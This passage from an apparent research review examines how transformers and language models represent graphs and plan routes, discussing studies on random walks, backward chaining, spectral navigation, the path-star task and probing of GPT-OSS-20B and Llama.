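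Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They fine-tuned Google's language model Gemma 2 9B on action sequences for two puzzles. In one, Blocksworld, the model moves blocks one at a time to build a required stack, so each arrangement of blocks is a node and each action is an edge. Every example stated a goal and a starting arrangement, and each training set had the same number of examples. Only the source of the actions differed. One set used random walks of at most five actions, with the end of each walk as the goal. Another used random walks that never returned to an earlier arrangement, and the last used efficient plans from a conventional planning program.

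All the models reached at least 97% of the goals on new Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, the sizes used in training. The researchers then checked how often a model ranked every legal next action above every illegal one, and tested the models on larger problems:

| Training data | All legal actions ranked first | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 10 blocks | Fully legal plans, 10 blocks |
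|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 0% | 0% | 58% |
| Random walks without returns | 36% | 53% | 0% | 4% |
| Efficient plans | 9% | 59% | 6% | 10% |

Models trained on random walks learned to predict which actions were possible, but not how to reach goals in larger problems. This may be partly because the walks were short and larger stacks need longer plans. The 9% for the model trained on efficient plans also understates what it had learned, because linear probes could separate legal from illegal actions almost perfectly in all the models. Like the taxi models trained on shortest paths, the efficient-plan model had learned to give useless legal actions a low probability.

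The same study therefore supports half of the claim about exploratory data and counts against the other half. Exploratory data improved predictions of which moves were legal, but it was training on goals that made the model better at reaching them.

### Goal training that does transfer

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, combined both kinds of data. They trained eight-layer transformers on 10 million random walks across several large grid maps with some streets blocked. After this training, the model's routes were always legal but never the shortest. They then fine-tuned the model on shortest paths from just one of the maps, which had 2,000 nodes. On the other maps, which shared no nodes with that one, it produced a shortest path more than 90% of the time when the route was no longer than those in training.

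So goal-directed training does not prevent transfer. Two-layer models that Cohen and colleagues trained on shortest paths alone could also find routes through small graphs listed in the prompt. But the maps Tong and colleagues used for testing were new only for the shortest-path task. The model had already learned these maps' nodes and streets from random walks and stored them in its weights, so the experiment does not show that it could navigate a map it had just encountered.

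A way of using stored maps seems to have carried over. Tong and colleagues trained a probe to read the remaining distance to the goal on one map and tested it on another. It picked the right one of ten distance ranges 86.3% of the time at layer 5, compared with 35.9% at the start of the network. This is consistent with the model following the same rule, moving toward the goal, on every map it has stored. However, only a nonlinear probe worked well, and such a probe might calculate the distance itself from two encoded positions. The researchers did not edit the distance to see whether the route changed.

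Using more varied start–goal pairs also improved success on other maps. With the same small number of training examples, the success rate was 94% when every example had a different pair, but 82% when the researchers used fewer pairs with 32 routes each. Covering more of the training map mattered more than pairing each start with more destinations. When the examples included only 4% of the nodes, recombining them never raised success above 29%.

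The model still struggled with routes longer than those in training, which had at most 20 moves. Its success rate fell to 77.4% on routes of 21 to 30 moves and to 53.0% on routes of 31 to 40. To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two halves of familiar length and tested them separately. Even when the model could solve both halves, it solved the full route only 81.1% of the time in the shorter group and 58.9% in the longer one. The model could do most of what the long routes required, but it became less reliable at combining the parts in a single run.

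### Reaching goals without planning a path

A model can also learn to navigate a new environment from a record of earlier exploration there. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained three-layer transformers to do this. Each prompt listed remembered steps, giving for each one the agent's state, its action, the next state and whether it had found a reward. The states were identified only by random vectors that changed with each environment. The prompt ended with the agent's current state, and the model had to predict the best action for reaching the reward. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning because the model learns from rewards in its prompt without any change to its weights.

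In open five-by-five grids, the model performed almost as well as possible once its remembered steps included a single reward. When those steps showed only a roundabout route, it took a direct shortcut in more than 60% of tests, whereas random choices produced one in about 2%.

A model that planned a path at this point would need information about the states between the agent and the reward. To test whether the model used this information, Fang and Rajan estimated how much each remembered step contributed to the decision, and they blocked the current state's attention to selected steps. Steps near the agent and near the reward mattered, but those in between had little effect, and the model could choose correctly without them. They also did not find a usable gradient of value, in which states closer to the reward have higher scores and an agent can follow the rising scores to reach it.

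On the grids, the model instead computed the direction to the reward. By layer 2, linear decoders could read both the agent's position and the angle to the reward, even in environments the decoders had not been trained on. Blocking attention to steps near the agent or the reward did the most damage in that layer, which suggests that the model compares the two positions there. It then moves toward the reward, much as the taxi model follows a compass direction.

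This rule is enough on an open grid, where no walls block a straight path. The grid's layout was also the same in every environment, and neighbouring states had similar vectors, which gave the model a clue about how the states fit together. It is therefore unsurprising that the model did not plan paths on these grids.

Fang and Rajan also used tree-shaped mazes, where straight-line direction is no help. The training mazes varied in their branches, and the test maze was a full tree of 127 states that the researchers had kept out of training. A small version shows the method they propose for the model:

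```
          A
        /   \
       B     C
      / \   / \
     D   E F   G
```

Suppose the reward is at E. As the model processes the remembered steps, it tags those on the route from the root, A, to the reward. If the agent is at G, which is not on that route, the model applies a default rule and moves it up to C and then to A. The agent then follows the tagged steps, left at A and right at B, to reach E. In a tree, this always produces the shortest route.

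The evidence for the tags is good. A decoder could determine from a remembered step's representation whether that step lay on the route to the reward. Restricting the current state's final-layer attention to steps on the tagged route that involved that state did not affect the decision.

The tags make it less clear that the model does not plan. To tag a step halfway down the tree, the model has to connect it with other steps that lead to the reward, and the researchers propose that it does this backwards, from the reward to the root. This resembles a backward search that the model runs while reading its memories, storing the results for later. Their tests rule out the model retrieving the whole path at the moment of decision, but it may have done equivalent work earlier.

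### How wandering can teach distance

Random walks on a graph contain information about distance. A walk cannot reach a node in fewer moves than the shortest path requires, and with enough walks some will arrive in exactly that many. In the six-node map with a dead end, (1,0) and (2,0) are next to each other on the page but five moves apart. One in 16 random walks from (1,0) reaches (2,0) in exactly five moves, and none gets there sooner. Anyone who recorded enough walks could therefore work out the distance without seeing a shortest-path example.

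Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, turn this idea into a learning method. Their model estimates how much more likely a walk is to be at place $y$ when it was at $x$ some $\tau$ steps earlier:

$$G(x,y,\tau) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x,\tau)}{p_0(y)}$$

Here $p_0(y)$ is a reference probability for $y$ that does not depend on where the walk was before. For a walk with very small steps, they show that

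$$-4\alpha\tau\, G(x,y,\tau) \to d(x,y)^2 \quad \text{as } \tau \to 0$$

where $\alpha$ measures how fast the walk spreads and $d$ is the length of the shortest route around any walls. Over short times, a place just behind a wall therefore scores lower than one that is farther away in a straight line but easier to reach.

Over longer times, $G$ depends more on how regions connect. If two rooms are joined by a narrow doorway, the position of a random walk soon stops depending on the corner where it started, but it depends on the starting room for much longer. After a very long time, the starting point makes no difference. A planner therefore needs an intermediate $\tau$. In open space, the best value grows with the square of the distance to the goal, because a random walk takes about four times as long to spread twice as far.

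To reach a goal $g$, a separate model predicts the place $x'$ that each possible action leads to from $x$. The planner scores the improvement as

$$\Delta_\tau = e^{G(x',g,\tau)} - e^{G(x,g,\tau)}$$

One version takes the action with the largest improvement at any $\tau$. After training on four million random steps in each maze, it reached 97% of randomly chosen goals in a large maze and 85% in a giant one. It learns distances only in the areas that random movement covers, so on a fixed set of harder tasks in the large maze, its success rate was 92% after exploring the whole maze, 56% after exploring three-quarters of it and 9% after a quarter.

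Kong and colleagues supply the time intervals and the planning rule themselves, whereas a next-token predictor such as the grid transformers would have to learn to use any distances it stored. The random-walk models of Emami and colleagues show that a model can fail to learn this.

The method also learns each maze separately, and Kong and colleagues leave open whether it transfers to unseen environments. After 100,000 steps in the large maze, or about 136 visits to each cell, it succeeded on only 45% of the harder tasks. A 120-step walk on a four-by-four grid visits each node fewer than eight times on average. Counting arrivals can explain how a model stores a map's distances after long training on it, but a map that appears only in the prompt offers too few examples. On an open grid, a model can instead work out coordinates from the moves, but coordinates give the wrong distance wherever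 a wall forces a detour.

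## When transformers search a graph given in the prompt

Researchers have proposed three procedures by which small transformers choose a first move when the prompt lists only a graph's links and gives no coordinates. All three can run on the same tree, in which links run downwards:

```
        A
       / \
      B   C
     / \   \
    D   E   F
    |
    G

D G, C F, B E, B D, A C, A B   from A to G:   A      next token: B
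```

Both B and C lead onwards, so the model can choose between them only by using links further down.

### Climbing from the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their six-layer model on 150,000 trees, and it then gave the complete route from root to goal in 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. They found that it mainly uses backward chaining, which starts at the goal and climbs one link per layer:

1. In layer 1, an attention head copies the first node of each link to the position of the second, much as the maze solvers gather each connection at a semicolon. The G in `D G` now also carries D. At the last position, the head copies in the goal, G.
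2. In layer 2, the head at the last position finds the link that ends at G and copies D.
3. In layer 3, it finds the link that ends at D and copies B.
4. In layer 4, it copies A, the current node, and the climb ends. B, the node below A on this chain, is the next move.

The first layer only prepares the links, so a model with $L$ layers can climb $L-1$ of them, or five in this case.

The best evidence comes from swapping activations between trees. If layer 3 writes the node two links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node, however much they differ elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps for every layer and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

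$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{swapped}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, and the score is 1 for the intact model and 0 for random guessing. The score was close to 1 for goals up to five links away. This test, called causal scrubbing, is stricter than ordinary patching because it checks both whether an activation matters and which variable it represents.

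On longer routes, the first four layers still passed but the last two did not, partly because the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial routes at positions that hold no information it still needs, such as commas, and the last layers join them to the route that starts at the goal. A probe could read the partial routes after layer 4 with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.93. Replacing the activations at these positions with those from another tree had no effect for goals up to four links away, very little at five, and a clear effect beyond that.

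The last two layers also apply a heuristic. For every link that does not leave the current node, they lower the score of the node it leads to and raise the score of the node it leaves. At A, if every link counts equally, B gains two points, C gains one, D stays the same, and E, F and G each lose one. The heuristic favours neighbours that are not dead ends but ignores the goal, so it would still favour B if the goal were F.

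Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on links in shuffled order but analysed only prompts that list them from the bottom of the tree up, as above. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the order affects where the model can combine links. Early checks on other orders suggested similar mechanisms with some variations.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Climbing is simple in a tree because only one link leads to each node. In the graphs of Saparov and colleagues, several links can lead to the same node. They found that their models instead store, at each node's position, a set of nodes that can be reached from it. Each layer merges these sets. In an idealised version, the first round adds the nodes one link away, and in every later round each node adds the sets of all the nodes already in its own:

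| Node | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A B C | A B C D E F | all seven |
| B | B D E | B D E G | B D E G |
| C | C F | C F | C F |
| D | D G | D G | D G |

After round 2, B's set contains G and C's does not, so the model should move to B. Each round after the first doubles the range, to two links, then four, then eight. The method depends on one-way links, because if every link ran both ways, both B and C could reach G and the sets would not show which was nearer.

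*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that the distance a transformer can search in a graph can grow exponentially with its number of layers. Depth-first search follows one route until it ends, then backs up and tries another. For every $k \geq 3$, a $k$-layer transformer can choose its next node in a depth-first search by checking what lies within $1 + 2^{k-3}$ links, which is two links with three layers and nine with six. The paper also proves that two-layer transformers can learn depth-first search from suitably chosen training data and apply it to unseen graphs.

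Whether a model learns such a method depends heavily on its training examples. Saparov and colleagues measure difficulty by lookahead, the length of the correct route or the longest wrong one, whichever is shorter. On the small tree, the correct route has three links and the wrong one, through C to F, has two, so the lookahead is 2. Most random graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger values become exponentially rarer. A model trained on random graphs can therefore do well by checking a step or two ahead.

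The researchers therefore built a balanced training set, in which every lookahead was equally common and simple heuristics did not help. They trained six-layer models on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes. The model trained on ordinary random graphs did poorly at larger lookaheads, including some in its training data. The model trained on the balanced set was nearly perfect on every kind of test graph. When the training lookaheads stopped at 12, the model could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

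To find out how the balanced models worked, Saparov and colleagues changed one attention weight at a time and recorded which changes lowered the score of the model's answer. They then altered node names and positions to see what information each important weight depended on. A program combined the results into a diagram for each prompt. They counted a prompt as explained if every node on the route reached the final output through an unbroken chain of merges. Almost all prompts met this criterion in the trained models, but not in an untrained one.

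The merges were often smaller than they could have been, so the range did not fully double at each layer. That would explain why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed at lookaheads slightly above 14. The analysis discarded any attention that fitted neither a merge nor a copy from nodes reachable from the start or goal. The analysis is good evidence that the models merge sets, but it cannot show that they do nothing else, as Saparov and colleagues acknowledge.

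Larger graphs were much harder to learn. With eight layers, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the maximum graph size grew. Adding parameters did not help, as a model's size had no clear relation to the amount of training it needed for graphs of up to 31 nodes. Having the model write out a depth-first search step by step reduced the number of layers it needed, but larger graphs were still difficult.

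### Distances from the spectrum of a graph

Cohen and colleagues used graphs with two-way links, where reachability alone cannot pick a move. Two-layer models learned to find shortest paths in graphs of up to 10 nodes, while one-layer models could not. The researchers found no sign of a search that spreads from node to node. They propose that the model gives each link a position in an abstract space and moves along whichever link is nearest to one that touches the goal. They call this procedure Spectral Line Navigation:

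1. Build the line graph, which has one node for every link in the original graph. Join two of these nodes if their links share an endpoint.
2. Form the normalised Laplacian of the line graph. This matrix has 1 on the diagonal, $-1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ where links $i$ and $j$ touch, and 0 elsewhere, where $d_i$ is the number of links that touch link $i$.
3. Find the eigenvectors with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every link one number, and links near each other in the graph tend to get similar numbers.
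4. At each move, compare the links at the current node with the links at the goal, and take the link with the smallest distance.

If the links of the small tree run both ways, the first eigenvector gives these values, up to a common scale:

| C–F | A–C | A–B | B–E | B–D | D–G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.41 | −0.72 | −0.59 |

The only link at the goal is D–G. At A, the link to B is 0.59 away from D–G and the link to C is 1.59 away, so the rule leads to B. At B, the link to D is 0.13 away from D–G and the link to E is 0.17 away, so the rule leads to D and then to G.

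One eigenvector is not always enough. On a journey from G to F, the rule leads to D, where the link back to G is closer to C–F (1.59) than the link to B is (1.72), so the rule leads back to G. Adding the second eigenvector narrowly fixes the route. With both eigenvectors scaled to length 1, the distance is 0.990 for the link to G and 0.988 for the link to B.

Two findings led Cohen and colleagues to this procedure. First, one attention head in the second layer focuses on links at the current node, and another focuses on links at the goal. The current-node head gives less weight to the link the model has just used, which could prevent reversals like the one at D. Second, distances between the model's link embeddings after layer 1 correlate with distances between the eigenvector positions, at 0.92 in a model with four heads. The researchers calculated this correlation after averaging the model's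 distances over 100 relabelled and reshuffled copies of each graph.

The procedure found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, compared with 99.42% for the model. The number of eigenvectors it used varied by graph. One was enough for about 80% of graphs, and Cohen and colleagues report how many the others needed to succeed. The 99.32% therefore seems to rely on choosing the number for each graph after seeing what works, which a model cannot do. Unlike Khona and colleagues, who compared their rule's routes with their model's, Cohen and colleagues did not compare the procedure's routes with the model's. They also did not report whether the procedure and the model failed on the same graphs.

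The researchers predicted that if the model represents the whole Laplacian of the line graph, its vectors should need at least as many dimensions as the graph has links, which can be 45 with 10 nodes. In their tests, models with 64 dimensions learned the task, while models with 32 learned it only when the graphs had at most 25 links. This supports the idea that the model keeps track of every link, although other methods that do so might need as many dimensions. The researchers did not edit the link embeddings to see whether the route changed, or explain how a single layer could compute the eigenvectors.

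### When training favours a shortcut

Even if a model has enough layers for a general method, it may learn something simpler in training. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Their model receives a graph's complete table of links and must determine, for every pair of nodes, whether a path joins them.

The table is a matrix $A$ with a 1 wherever two nodes share a link, and also on the diagonal. The entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ in the power $A^k$ is positive exactly when they are at most $k$ links apart. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyse, a layer computes

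$$\text{Attn}(h) = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\text{ReLU}(h W h^\top)\,h$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes and $h$ starts out containing $A$. This expression multiplies three copies of $h$, so the first layer can produce $A^3$, the second $A^9$, and layer $L$ a power of $3^L$. An $L$-layer model can therefore solve every graph whose diameter, the longest distance between two connected nodes, is at most $3^L$. Ye and colleagues also prove that this limit is exact if the weights are not negative. For any such weights, some graph of diameter $3^L + 1$ defeats the model.

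In the small tree with two-way links, F and G are five links apart, so one layer is too few and two are enough. In tests, two-layer models were at least 99% accurate only on pairs up to 9 links apart, and three-layer models only on pairs up to 27 links apart, even though the researchers had not forced the weights to be non-negative. An ordinary two-layer transformer had the same 9-link limit.

Training on graphs beyond the limit makes the model rely more on a shortcut. Ye and colleagues show that, under certain symmetry assumptions, the weights split into two parts. One computes the matrix powers. The other is the shortcut, which ignores routes and predicts a path whenever both nodes have many links. This is often right in random graphs. When two connected nodes are too far apart for the first part, only the shortcut can reduce the loss, so training strengthens it. Training on graphs with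 separate pieces weakens the shortcut, because there it predicts paths that do not exist.

Two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. They nearly always failed on graphs made of two separate 10-node chains, even though no distance in a chain exceeded 9, the longest they can handle. When the researchers trained the same model only on graphs within that limit, it succeeded on the chains. Adding a few graphs beyond the limit to the training data did no harm, but training only on much easier graphs did not work. One-layer models, which can handle a diameter of 3, did not learn a general method from graphs with diameters up to 2.

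The shape of the graph can matter as well as its diameter. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), models reached near-perfect accuracy on grids but failed to generalise on disconnected chains. The paper suggests that grids are easier because their nodes fit into a low-dimensional space, where a model can work out which nodes connect.

### The path-star task

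A different kind of shortcut comes from how language models learn to generate sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated it in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) with path-star graphs, the star-shaped graphs that Noroozizadeh and colleagues later used. The goal is at the end of one arm. Removing E from the small tree and adding a node H below F gives an example with two arms, B–D–G and C–F–H. If the goal is G, the model receives the links in random order and must write the route `A B D G`.

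With $d$ arms, trained models found the right route only about $1/d$ of the time, no better than guessing, even though they could have solved the task by tracing the single chain back from G. This happened with transformers trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, even after they had fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly.

The cause is the input the model receives during training. When it has to predict D, that input already contains the correct previous node, B, so the model only has to look up the link that leaves B. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. The cheat works for every node on the route except the first, which the model can learn only by discovering a whole chain of lookups. If each of four lookups had 10 candidate operations, the model would have to find one combination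 among 10,000 with almost no guidance.

To confirm that the models had learned the cheat, the researchers gave them the first node of a random arm. The models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Training on reversed routes, which start at the goal, made the task learnable because every step then takes one lookup. On some of the easier graphs, hiding the previous nodes during training also made the task learnable.

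Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a model could learn the same kind of graph when it stored the links in its weights, so the failure is in learning to chain links given in the prompt.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that small changes make the task learnable with ordinary next-token training, at least on small graphs. One change places the goal anywhere on the arm instead of always at its end. If the goal is D, the model only has to trace back one link to find B, and it can build on that to learn longer traces. The cheat still works for the later nodes, so eliminating it is not essential. Training on arms of different lengths helped for the same reason.

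This probably explains why Brinkmann and colleagues' model learned to climb from the goal with next-token training. In the original tree, the model also has to choose between D and E at B, and this choice requires climbing only one link from G. Removing E removes this easier version of the problem. Frydenlund directly supported the idea by showing that models trained on trees with extra branches could solve path-star graphs.

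Another of Frydenlund's experiments suggests that the hard part is following an arm rather than choosing one. Models had to list each arm's first node together with its last. They learned to put the first nodes in the right order but could not match them with the last nodes, although this only required following each arm. None of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous.

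Changing what the model predicts can also help. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model that learned to rank tokens by how soon they would appear solved graphs with five arms perfectly, while ordinary next-token training failed. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy for diffusion models, which can fill in the tokens of a route in any order. These models succeeded by working back from the goal, but in some training runs they never learned this order and ended up guessing. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that any graph with junctions is a combination of star graphs, so the difficulty may extend to other shapes.

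### How long a chain can training discover?

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the cheat by asking only for the first node. They trained each model on arms of a single length, so it could not build up from shorter ones, and allowed no written reasoning. The table gives the longest arms, in links, on which each model learned to do better than chance:

| Model | Longest arms learned |
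|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 5 |

GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model that the researchers could not fine-tune, managed seven links when the prompt included worked examples. The small transformer's limit is consistent with Frydenlund's results, in which the shortest arms on which ordinary training failed had four links.

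These limits are far below what the architecture allows. Eight layers are enough to climb seven links one at a time, and increasing the layers to 32 did not help the small transformer. Models trained on arms of five links could also handle arms of up to eight, although training directly on six or more had failed. The main difficulty is therefore discovering the method. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the trace from the goal, the models learned to solve arms of 20 links in 20 training updates.

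The limit for GPT-4o is less certain than the others because the researchers fine-tuned it on only 100 examples per task. Saparov and colleagues' models handled much longer lookaheads. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to those models' training, which mixed easy and hard cases.

### Search or a distance rule

Merging reachable sets is a search, because it covers several routes before the model chooses a move. Backward chaining is a simple case of search, since breadth-first search run backwards from G would find D, then B, then A, the same nodes the layers copy. Spectral Line Navigation is a move-toward-goal rule that computes its distances from the prompt instead of storing them in the weights. Counting links and avoiding dead ends are heuristics that do not trace a route to the goal.

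A model's errors can help distinguish these methods. A climb that runs out of layers should end on the right branch but short of the start. Xu and colleagues found this pattern when they tested language models on arms longer than those in training. In one model, 95% of the wrong answers were nodes further along the correct arm. A distance rule should instead fail when two routes are almost the same length, however long they are. This matches the results from Cohen and colleagues' models, where longer paths were not always harder and most failures involved graphs with many routes only slightly longer than the shortest.

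The number of layers is also informative. Two layers could climb only one link, so Cohen and colleagues' models cannot be using backward chaining of that kind. They could in principle be using something like matrix powers, since Ye and colleagues' two-layer models cover nine links, the greatest possible distance in a 10-node graph. (Those models receive a complete table of links, though, while Cohen and colleagues' models have to assemble each link from separate tokens.)

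The two explanations are hard to separate by correlation. When a suitably scaled link matrix is multiplied by itself many times, the result is dominated by its leading eigenvectors, which the spectral procedure also uses. A model that repeatedly averaged information over neighbouring links could therefore produce embeddings that resemble the eigenvectors without using them to compute distances.

An intervention could provide stronger evidence. On the small tree, a researcher could move the embedding of the link A–C close to that of D–G. A model that follows the distance rule should then go to C, even though C does not lead to G. In a model that stores reachable sets, the corresponding edit would add G to the set at C. Backward chaining is the best supported of the three mechanisms because Brinkmann and colleagues' swaps already provide this kind of evidence.

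## Navigation in pretrained language models

Researchers who train small transformers on generated graphs can check which routes appeared in the training data, but outsiders can rarely do this for a pretrained language model. A model cannot recall a whole route through a newly generated maze, but its training text probably includes many similar puzzles, along with worked examples of breadth-first search that it could imitate.

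In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023), Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues guarded against memorised answers by writing text versions of experiments in which people had learned graphs from videos or images. GPT-4 scored 0.99 out of 1 on paths of one step, 0.82 on two steps and 0.55 on three. It could list which rooms were connected, yet more than 20% of its four-step plans used a link that did not exist. The researchers concluded that the models of the time succeeded mainly when the prompt spelled out the whole route.

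### Looking for search inside Llama

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses breadth-first or depth-first search. Their prompt described a small tree of rooms, two steps deep, and asked a yes-or-no question about a path from the lobby to a goal room.

They assumed that each layer might carry out one step of a search. In each of the 32 layers, they found the two rooms with the most similar activations and treated that pair as the link the model was examining. They then compared this sequence of links with every order in which the two algorithms could explore the tree. On average, 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search and 24% matched depth-first search. The larger Llama-3.1-70B did not match either algorithm closely.

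Attention followed a clearer pattern. The final token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path than to rooms on the wrong one in 14 layers, and significantly less in three. *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?* (2025) suggests that attention shifts step by step towards the correct path, without an exhaustive search. It adds that the results do not support the idea that the model relies on an accurate map.

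The poor match does not rule out backward chaining or the merging of sets of reachable nodes, because neither would produce a sequence of one link per layer. Backward chaining, the method that Brinkmann and colleagues found, would need only about three layers for this tree, and a model that merges sets handles many links in one layer. Backward chaining could also produce the same shift of attention towards the correct path, because it visits only the nodes between the goal and the start. The case study cannot separate these possibilities because it used one small tree and no interventions.

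### GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied navigation in much more detail. They gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a drawing of a grid, with one character per cell, and asked for one move at a time. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. The 300 grids were 7 to 15 cells a side and ranged from open spaces to mazes without loops.

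The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. It was 100% on grids without internal walls and 66.6% in the mazes. A rule of heading straight for the goal would produce this kind of decline, but so would a search that makes more mistakes on harder grids.

The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed each grid, and swapped its start and goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance, which suggests that the model was not strongly biased toward particular directions or layouts. The result does not show which procedure the model used, because a search and a distance rule should each work as well on a rotated grid as on the original.

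Useless objects affected the model's route. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference would do so about half the time.

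Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. But some of the model's attraction to keys may come from the prompt, which explained at length how keys work and stressed that the agent must collect the key before opening a door.

### Decoding the grid

To look for an internal map, the researchers read the activations at the last three tokens before the model began to reason. They trained a probe to use these activations and a cell's coordinates to label the cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding. On 11-by-11 grids, a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer labelled 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. They concluded that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly.

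The design of the linear probe undermines that conclusion. For activations $\mathbf{h}$ and a cell at $(x,y)$, its score for label $k$ is

$$s_k(x,y) = \mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{h} + a_k x + b_k y + c_k$$

Within one grid, $\mathbf{h}$ is the same for every cell, so each score changes at a constant rate across the grid. If "wall" has the highest score at two cells, it also has the highest score at every cell on the straight line between them. A probe that labels the outer walls correctly must therefore also label every cell inside them as wall. The probe would fail even if the model had a separate linear direction for every cell. A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each cell, much as Ivanitskiy and colleagues did for each possible wall of a maze.

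The nonlinear probe's 75.7% also needs a baseline. The outer walls make up 40 of the 121 cells, and a probe can learn where they are from the coordinates alone. Arghal and colleagues did not run the same probe on an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the score depends on what the model learned.

The positions of the agent and the goal are better evidence, because they change from grid to grid. The probe's best guess for each was less than two moves from the true position on average, even on the largest grids. It also labelled several nearby cells as the agent or goal, which the researchers interpret as a coarse map inside the model. Some of these extra labels probably come from the probe's training. Each grid has only one agent and one goal, so the researchers repeated those examples until they were as common as the most common label. This encourages a probe to overuse the rare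 labels.

### Do the moves fit the decoded map?

Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves, because a move that is wrong on the real grid might be right on an inaccurate internal map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many mistakes come from an inaccurate map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

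But the model's moves fit the real grid slightly better, with an average of 86.9% optimal on it. The researchers' figures imply that on seven-by-seven grids, about 9% of moves were optimal only on the real grid and about 1% only on the decoded map. On 15-by-15 grids, both figures were about 13%. If the decoded map accurately showed what the model used, it should have predicted the moves better than the real grid did, so the probe probably introduced many of the map's errors.

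The 57.9% is also hard to interpret because, in open space, two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal, so many mistaken moves would look optimal on an unrelated map too. Allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal raised the agreement above the figure for the real grid, but it also made more moves count as correct.

After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate decoder's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Activations from before the reasoning better predicted sequences of five or more moves, although only 7.3% of five-move predictions were entirely correct. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the grid to the immediate action. However, the text often already states the chosen move by the end of the reasoning, so a simpler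 explanation may be that the last tokens only have to copy it.

### Patching the grid

The researchers then used activation patching to try to change the model's moves. They made pairs of seven-by-seven grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and shared no optimal move. They copied activations from one run to the other at the grid tokens, only the changed cells, or the tokens just before or after the reasoning.

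Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once changed it, but only at the grid tokens or the token just before the answer. In control pairs where the right move was the same, patching never changed the answer.

Neither all-layer result shows that the model uses the decoded map. Replacing the vectors at every layer for the grid tokens is almost the same as giving the model the other grid. Doing so for the token before the answer also replaces the final vector, from which the model computes that answer. The failed edits do not rule out that the model uses the map, because they covered only three layers, one at a time, and information can reach the answer through other layers and tokens. A more informative test would change only the encoded position of the goal and check whether the model moves toward the new position.

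### Maps that form without being used

Other language models develop map-like representations from a random walk in the prompt but have trouble using them. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, arranged unrelated words on a line or a grid. For the grids, they showed the models a long random walk from word to word. They measured how map-like the activations were with a ratio:

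$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The ratio falls as the vectors of neighbouring words move closer together. In three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, which have 4 to 27 billion parameters, the ratio generally fell as the walk went on.

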